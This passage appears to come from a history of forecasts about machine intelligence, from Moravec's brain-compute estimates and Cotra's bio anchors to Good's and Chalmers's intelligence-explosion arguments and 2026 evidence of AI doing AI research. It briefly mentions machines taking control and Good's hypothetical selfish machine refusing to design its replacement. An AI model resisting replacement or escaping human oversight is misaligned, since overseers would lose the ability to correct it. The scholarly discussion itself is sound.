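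The scale is flawed because a system can change state unpredictably without doing useful work. A box of gas, for example, would score higher than any brain. The comparison was also uneven, because Moravec counted every change the brain's parts could make but only the instructions the PDP-10 could execute. He noted that if someone could rewire the processor's components for each new task, about 100,000 of them would manage a trillion bits a second. That would shrink the gap from a factor of about a million to a factor of 40. Most of the gap on this scale therefore came from using a machine that could be reprogrammed instead of rebuilt for each task.

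He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors went into washing machines and cars, and tenfold over the next five. In 1976, about $1,000 bought the parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. By 1986, a million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough to match a brain.

This forecast was much too optimistic. By Moravec's own later account, a machine roughly equivalent to a PDP-10, performing a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought only a thousand of them.

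A year after the essay, Moravec (1977) suggested in *Intelligent Machines* that his colleagues rarely mentioned the problem because they felt nothing could be done about it and feared that AI would lose funding if it looked impractical.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false."

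Moravec and McCarthy both assumed that a general-purpose computer could be as intelligent as a person, but they disagreed about which of Turing's conditions was still unmet. Moravec thought it was mainly speed and storage, while McCarthy thought it was the program, as he had in 1955. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins." McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

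McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own numbers. If a thousand operations of 160 seconds each are enough to process a picture fully, the PDP-10 could do it in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 could process the picture in nine hours. So if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

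This is a good argument, because a slower computer only delays the answer. It shows that Moravec did not know which thousand operations to use. But speed also affects how quickly people can find the right ones. At two days a run, a researcher gets fewer than 200 tries a year. Moravec had written in the essay that faster machines would let people compare schemes by experiment and improve the ones that worked.

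Nobody has written the program needed to test McCarthy's claim about existing computers. The claim was bold because the PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, a hundredth of what Turing had thought the imitation game would need.

### From the retina to the brain

Twenty-two years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from a better basis for comparison, the retina. Neuroscientists understood this part of the nervous system unusually well, and robot-vision programs could already do its job.

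1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections per image, which would take a computer 100 million instructions.
3. It handles about ten images a second, so it does the work of 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it does the work of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

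The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec gave the retina's size as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre would make the brain only 30,000 times as large. Scaling by the number of neurons would lower the estimate further, to a million MIPS, because he put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In effect, he credited each neuron in the brain with 1,000 instructions a second and each one in the retina with 10. Larger cells may well do more, but size is only indirect evidence of how much more.

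Moravec acknowledged that 1,000 instructions a second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was counting on very efficient programs that would do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time without imitating each one. Such programs existed for the retina but not for most of the brain. His hardware estimate therefore depends on considerable progress in software.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction,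 so the check provides little evidence for the estimate. Kasparov was also not examining 200 million positions a second. If he needed far less computing because he had a better method, the match shows little about how much computing his brain could do.

The figure for memory was similar. At one byte for each of 100 trillion connections between neurons, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, which is close to Turing's highest estimate.

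Universality allowed Moravec to put insects, people and chess machines on one chart. He rated each by the smallest universal computer that could imitate its behaviour. The imitation works in only one direction, since a 100-million-MIPS computer might imitate a person, but a person doing calculations by rule manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS universal computer at chess, but only a 1,000-MIPS one at anything else. Moravec called universality "an almost magical property", but added that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for the job.

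### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

If hardware was what limited AI, AI should have improved as computers did. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI disappointed many people. Moravec argued that AI programs had not received the extra power. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000, and both kinds of machine ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

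Computer chess supports this explanation. Manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, and the programs improved steadily throughout the stall. But chess suits brute-force search unusually well, so its progress doesn't show that the rest of AI would have advanced as steadily with the same machines.

Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. According to the summary in Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, personal computers had passed 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed to become a million times faster, which is twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, until 2027 at one every 18 months (the pace of the 1980s), and until 2037 at one every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s.

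He had given several earlier dates. Moravec set out the history himself in 2004:

| When he made it | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | What he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in brains and circuits | 10^12 | About ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
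| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, yet his predicted date for machine intelligence has barely moved since the mid-1980s. This stability is less reassuring than it looks, because the higher estimate would have pushed the date back if computing had not also started to get cheaper faster, which Moravec called fortunate.

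### Software from neuroscience

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower limit on the brain's computing power and calculated an upper limit from the signals between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 1.5 × 10^12. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024, though AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful.

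Moravec had said little about where the program would come from. Bostrom added the premise that it would come from neuroscience. If programmers could copy the way a young brain learns, they would not have to copy an adult brain in detail. He thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules, and that its inborn structure might be fairly simple. In newborn ferrets, for example, the part of the brain that normally handles sound became sensitive to visual features when researchers connected it to the eyes. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough for this by about 2012.

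The experiments suggest that much of the cortex is a general-purpose learner, but they don't show how hard it is to discover its learning rules. The rule behind today's AI didn't come from studying the cortex. Engineers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to adjust the strengths of the connections. Bostrom had described it as biologically unrealistic and poor at handling more than a few thousand neurons. He was right that a few general learning rules could achieve a lot, but he underestimated backpropagation.

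In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's figure. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50 per cent.

### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match this around 2020. He too expected to learn the software from the brain, by scanning it in ever finer detail.

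Kurzweil added a law of history, the law of accelerating returns. He argued that when one kind of component reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so computing power keeps growing exponentially and the growth itself speeds up. Moravec had drawn a similar curve, but he treated it as a trend that engineers kept going for commercial reasons. Bostrom was more cautious still and thought the trend had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years.

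The acceleration has not continued in the chips people now use for AI. Moravec reported that computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s. The research group Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

### Counting the cost of training

All these forecasts estimated the power needed to run a mind. A program that learns also has to be trained, and training can take far more computing. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. A machine that did 10^14 operations a second would have needed about 32 years to train it.

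Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and then copy the results into every robot. But he did not include the factory's computers in his forecast.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She also assumed that existing machine learning methods would work if people trained large enough systems for long enough.

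Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, describes how Cotra made several guesses at the computing required, which she called anchors. One was the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Others started from a human brain and varied with the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. She took a weighted average of the guesses, then projected how fast spending would rise, hardware would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the computing needed.

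Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the result as about a 15 per cent chance by 2036 and an even chance by about 2050. That year she moved the even-chance date to about 2040.

The anchors attracted much of the criticism, but Cotra's largest error was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The figure turned out to be about 3. Her main evidence was a study in which the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Progress on that task was already slower than it would be for frontier AI, and she rounded the rate down further. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

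Cotra's figures implied that effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of its use, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later figures give 10.7-fold. The error compounds, so a trillionfold increase would take 12 years at the later rate, if it held steady, instead of 22. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model in 2025, the model's forecast for human-level AI was 2030.

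Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected that a rate of algorithmic progress might not account for new ideas. McCarthy could have made the same objection to Moravec. Astral Codex Ten concludes that nothing so disruptive had happened by early 2026, though models that spend longer reasoning before they answer had brought a sudden improvement in 2024. The evidence so far favours Cotra on this point, because new ideas came steadily enough to measure, even though they mattered more than she expected.

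### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware has arrived on time. From the figures of Epoch AI, one can work out that 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, cost about $1,100 at the end of 2025. The same arithmetic gives prices for the other forecasts:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | Price in AI chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | $1,100 |
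| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 machine around 2020 | $230,000 |
| Bostrom's upper limit, 1998 | 10^17 | Top supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | $1.1 million |

These prices make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were. They cover only the chips, assume that the chips run at their theoretical top speed, and count a twentieth of a $26,000 chip, although the chip is sold only whole. The chips are also fast largely because they are specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, whereas Moravec counted the instructions of general-purpose computers.

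Moravec was right about the hardware, but that does not mean he was right about the brain. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips. Those chips had enough computing power to match 50 million human brains by Moravec's estimate, or about 50,000 by Bostrom's upper limit. They did not add the equivalent of 50 million people to the workforce. We can infer little about what a machine can do from its operations per second unless we also know what software it runs.

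The programs that computers run have improved enormously. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and growing computer power as a flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within half a century. Today's models prove theorems and converse well, although he placed conversation much higher than theorem proving. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that models were close to completing tasks that take people a day, and they have since passed that mark. Machines have not gained abilities in a fixed order as hardware improved, because their abilities also depend on what people have learned to train.

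Prices give a rough idea of how much hardware and software have each contributed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

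Roodman and Bye found that this was six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. Their series for computing ends in 2001, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. But their comparison implies that computing got about 1.5 times cheaper each year, almost the same as the recent rate for AI chips, so the missing decades probably make little difference. If chips account for a factor of 1.5 out of 13, other causes account for a factor of nearly 9.

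Not all of that is due to software. The first company to reach a given level of performance can charge a premium, which competition then removes. Roodman and Bye suggest this is one reason prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall fall, of five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, it also looked only at openly available models, where competition keeps margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left about threefold a year, a figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports alongside two similar estimates. Dividing Roodman and Bye's slower, later rate by the improvement in chips also gives about threefold a year, though this may be a coincidence.

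Better algorithms have recently cut the cost of a given ability about twice as fast as better chips have. This helps explain why forecasts based only on hardware prices were bound to mislead. It also supports McCarthy's view that the computers already available could do much more with better programs. But it does not show that a PDP-10 would have been enough, and researchers found many of the better programs by running experiments on enormous computers, much as Moravec had predicted.

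## Machines that design better machines

Forecasts based on the price of computing assume that people will keep designing chips and writing programs. If machines did this work, each improvement could speed up the next, and past trends would be a poor guide. In the late 1940s von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. A decade later Jack Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked what would happen if a machine could also design a better one.

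### A machine that builds a copy of itself

Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Yet it seems natural that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, because to build machine Y, machine X must apparently contain a complete description of Y and the equipment to carry it out. Von Neumann (1951) tried to resolve this conflict in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he had given in September 1948.

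He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float about in large numbers. Some parts combine signals, much like the idealised nerve cells of McCulloch and Pitts. Others are rigid bars, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld or cut. A chain of bars can serve as a tape, with an extra bar sticking out at a joint to mean 1 and no extra bar to mean 0. The self-reproducing machine has three components:

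- A is a constructor. Given a description of any machine made of these parts, it collects the parts and builds the machine.
- B is a copier. Given any description, it makes another just like it, without carrying it out.
- C is a controller that sets A and B to work in turn.

Call the three together D, and write I for the tape that describes D. Once someone has put I into D, this happens:

1. C starts A, which follows I as instructions and builds a second D. The new machine has a place for a tape, but the place is empty.
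2. C starts B, which copies I piece by piece.
3. C puts the copy into the new machine and lets it go.

There are now two machines, each with its own tape, and both can do the same again.

If the tape had to describe the whole machine, including itself, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this by having I describe only D. The machine follows I as instructions to build a new D, and copies I as data to supply the new machine's tape. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, calls these the decoded and undecoded roles of the description. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways, copying it when they divide and translating it to make proteins.

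The same trick lets a computer program print its own text. Here is an example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

In the brackets on the second line, the first s is the pattern and the second s is the text to insert into it. The program prints exactly these two lines.

Von Neumann took the principle from Turing. Turing's machine U reads a description of a machine and imitates it, while von Neumann's machine A reads a description and builds the machine. Von Neumann considered Turing's procedure "too narrow in one respect only", because its output was a marked tape and he wanted the output to be other machines. A can build machines more complicated than itself, just as U can imitate them, because the description supplies the extra complication.

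Turing's theorem does not guarantee that a constructor like A can exist, because the theorem is about symbols and A has to handle objects. Whether A is possible depends on the parts. Von Neumann did not explain how anyone would make them or where the machine would get its energy, and he told an audience in 1949 that he had left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. He later replaced the reservoir with an endless grid of squares, each of which has 29 possible states and responds to its four neighbours. This version is easier to treat mathematically because it has no floating parts to catch. Arthur Burks completed the design after von Neumann's death.

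### The threshold of complication

With a small change, the machine can also make something besides itself. If its tape describes D plus another device F, it builds both, and its offspring do the same. An accidental change to the tape's description of F produces offspring that make a slightly different device and pass the change on, while an accidental change to the description of D usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann compared the tape to a gene and these accidents to mutations.

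Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. In 1949 he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, and said that above it the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others of greater ability. But he admitted that he had no exact definition of complication, so this part of his theory is a conjecture.

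The machine can build something more complicated than itself only if it has a longer description to work from, and A, B and C can't write one. New descriptions have to come from a designer or from accidents, most of which do harm. Evolution shows that accidents and selection can produce brains, but it took billions of years. Von Neumann had shown in outline that machines could build better machines, but not that they could design them. He left open whether machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones, because nobody had defined "efficient". According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, his work was the first to suggest using such a machine for general-purpose manufacturing.

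### Turing's heretical theory

Turing thought that machines would overtake people by learning. Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, whose regular panel included Newman and Polanyi. He argued that people could build machines that learn from experience, and that once they had started to think "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." He added that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

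These are reasons to expect machines to keep learning after a person would have to stop. They do not imply that progress would accelerate, and Turing did not suggest that the machines would design their own successors.

### Good's explosion

In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, mostly about Rosenblatt's perceptrons, Good suggested that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he thought, was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

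I. J. Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a "critical size". If so, people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that the last steps towards such a machine would be cheap. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine,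 teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Good also looked for things that could go wrong. A selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, in which case people could let it improve itself by growing. A brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, "just as business organisations and countries can be too large." If machines did have a ceiling, he thought the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, but he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress for a long time. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

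### The argument of 1965

The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. If people can build a machine with an ordinary human intellect, then at double the cost they can probably build an ultraintelligent one, meaning a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
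2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would not have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

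Step 3 nearly follows from the definition. If people designed the machine and it is much better than people at designing machines, then it can probably design something better than itself. Step 4 does not follow in the same way, because the process continues only if the new machine can also improve on its own design, and being better than people does not guarantee that. The people who designed the first machine may have had advantages that it lacks, such as laboratories and thousands of colleagues.

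B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought Bowden had overlooked that, if it could be built, a machine far more intelligent than any person could probably be built for double the cost.

Good gave no calculation for this. Recent prices allow only a rough check, because they are prices for using a machine and he meant the cost of building one. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the budget buys what the original budget would buy about three months later. That is an improvement, but probably a much smaller one than he had in mind.

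### A neural network with a computer to help it

This argument does not depend on computers being interchangeable. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be "ultraparallel", with an enormous number of components working at once, rather than an ordinary computer. To make his discussion concrete, he assumed that it would include a large artificial neural network.

His reason was speed. He expected components to become about a million times faster than nerve cells, but the human cortex has about five billion nerve cells that can work in parallel, so a computer that simulated them one after another would still be thousands of times too slow. He was not certain, because nerve cells are unreliable and the brain might do much of its work several times over to guard against errors. A machine with reliable parts might then need far fewer operations.

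Since each cell has many connections, Good suggested giving the artificial ones tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two cells would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. Its teaching would be much like a child's, with reward, punishment and conversation. It would also have a large electronic computer "at its beck and call", for operations that people knew how to express as exact rules. In 1959 he had compared this division of labour to the one between the unconscious and conscious mind.

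An ordinary computer could in principle simulate such a network, given enough storage and time. Good argued that this would take too long, so his case relied on practical differences between machines that universality ignores. He correctly predicted that neural networks trained partly by reward would do well and would need highly parallel hardware, but he was wrong about the radios and the date. He thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He also expected the network to be separate from the computer, but that division has largely disappeared because today's networks are programs that run on digital chips.

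### Chalmers's reconstruction

Academic philosophers paid little attention to Good's argument until Chalmers gave it a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

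1. There will be AI before long, which he took to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that prevents people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He also measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machines have minds.

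Chalmers's first argument for premise 1 is close to Turing's of 1951. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that the simulation will count as AI. His second argument is that unthinking evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same much faster. The second argument leaves open what kind of machine they would build. Chalmers pointed out that even if Penrose is right and the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, people might build a machine that uses the same processes. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if the argument from universality failed.

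Universality also doesn't help beyond premise 1. Making a simulation of a brain more accurate would, at best, make it as intelligent as the brain. Faster hardware would make it think faster, but Chalmers did not count speed alone as greater intelligence. For premise 2 he needed what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. He thought machine learning was probably such a method, because people can improve the learning procedure or train for longer, and its record since then supports his view.

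Premise 3 contains Good's explosion. Suppose people create a machine, AI₁, that is, say, 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. AI₁ creates AI₂, which is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on until a machine is intelligent enough to count as AI++. This requires an assumption Good left out, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this a proportionality thesis.

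### Diminishing returns

Chalmers thought the most serious objection to the thesis was that the gains might get smaller. The table compares steady gains of 10 per cent with gains that shrink by a tenth or by half in each generation, and gives the total intelligence as a multiple of the starting level.

| Gains in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
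| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, ... | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, one of Chalmers's examples, machines that improve at a steady rate reach it in 49 generations. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, they never reach even three times human intelligence.

Chalmers replied that small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing helped design a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers added that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++, and that much faster machines would have some of the same effects even if their intelligence levelled off.

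The comparison with Turing is weak evidence. Turing's talent helped him design a computer, but the thesis requires a machine that is better at design than its designer, and his computer was not. Easy improvements also tend to come first, so a cleverer designer may face a harder problem. Chalmers's point about speed is better, because a machine that thinks like a good engineer but a thousand times faster would change engineering even if it could not improve itself.

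### Intelligence as more than one quantity

The numbers in the table depend on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. Many people doubt this, and even if one number summarises human abilities fairly well, it may not do so for machines. Today's models are a reason to take the doubt seriously, because they prove new theorems but did not acquire their abilities in the order Moravec expected.

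Chalmers showed that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, rather than a single quantity of intelligence. If we can write programs that are better programmers than we are, and each of these can write a proportionally better one, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will also increase if they are correlated with programming ability. Scientific ability might be one of these, but Chalmers thought the capacity to be happy was a less plausible candidate. He also suggested that a machine could be good at designing systems with an ability it lacked itself.

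This answers the objection but makes the conclusion much less definite. The argument gives no general reason to expect better programming to lead to better medicine or wiser politics, and each case has to be considered separately.

### Limits outside the machine

A brilliant designer may still have to wait for a factory to make the chips or for an experiment to finish. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much such delays limit the overall speedup. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work on a project ten times faster, and the other 20 per cent takes as long as before. The project then takes 28 per cent of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times faster.

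Chalmers acknowledged that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of something, such as energy. He thought there was enough energy for many generations of AI+, which would also find new ways of getting more. Machines might similarly take over the slow 20 per cent, or find methods that need fewer experiments. These replies make a permanent limit less likely, but they don't show that machines would overcome the limits quickly enough for an "explosion".

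### AI research by AI in 2026

AI now does a good deal of AI research, so evidence has begun to replace some of this speculation. An intelligence explosion requires that AI speed up research, and that the faster research produce AI that speeds it up even more.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

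A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic got this figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from records of its work in July and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

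The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is striking, even considering that Claude was rating Claude. But the figure measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the company's code. Amdahl's law would predict such a modest speed-up, despite AI's large share of the work, if people still did the slowest parts.

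One of those parts is deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this that used difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The increase suggests that AI is getting better at choosing the next step as well as carrying it out.

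Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

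### A sudden fall in prediction errors

The most dramatic sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

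The faster fall in loss could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. An OpenAI executive had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the fall in loss should soon slow again, but if AI is driving the improvement, the loss should keep falling quickly or fall even faster. A few months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

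Broader measures of capability did not change pace at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR has since offered to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of written reasoning, and the loss does not measure this. Even as a hypothesis, it is a good reason not to treat a sevenfold change in the loss as a sevenfold change in the growth of intelligence.

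Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Some people attribute this to AI helping with the research. In 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when AI was not yet good enough to help much. OpenAI had just begun training models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. In an intelligence explosion, a company's progress would be expected to speed up repeatedly, but on this index each company has sped up only once.

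AI now helps design better AI, as Good expected, and probably makes the work somewhat faster. The argument depends on whether each generation speeds up the next by as much as the last one did, which is still unknown.

People might also decide to stop the process. Chalmers thought the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen was that people lacked the motivation or deliberately prevented it, though he doubted that prevention could work forever. When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss curve. He thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, but agreed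 that shared measures were needed because "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

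## How early transhumanists used the idea

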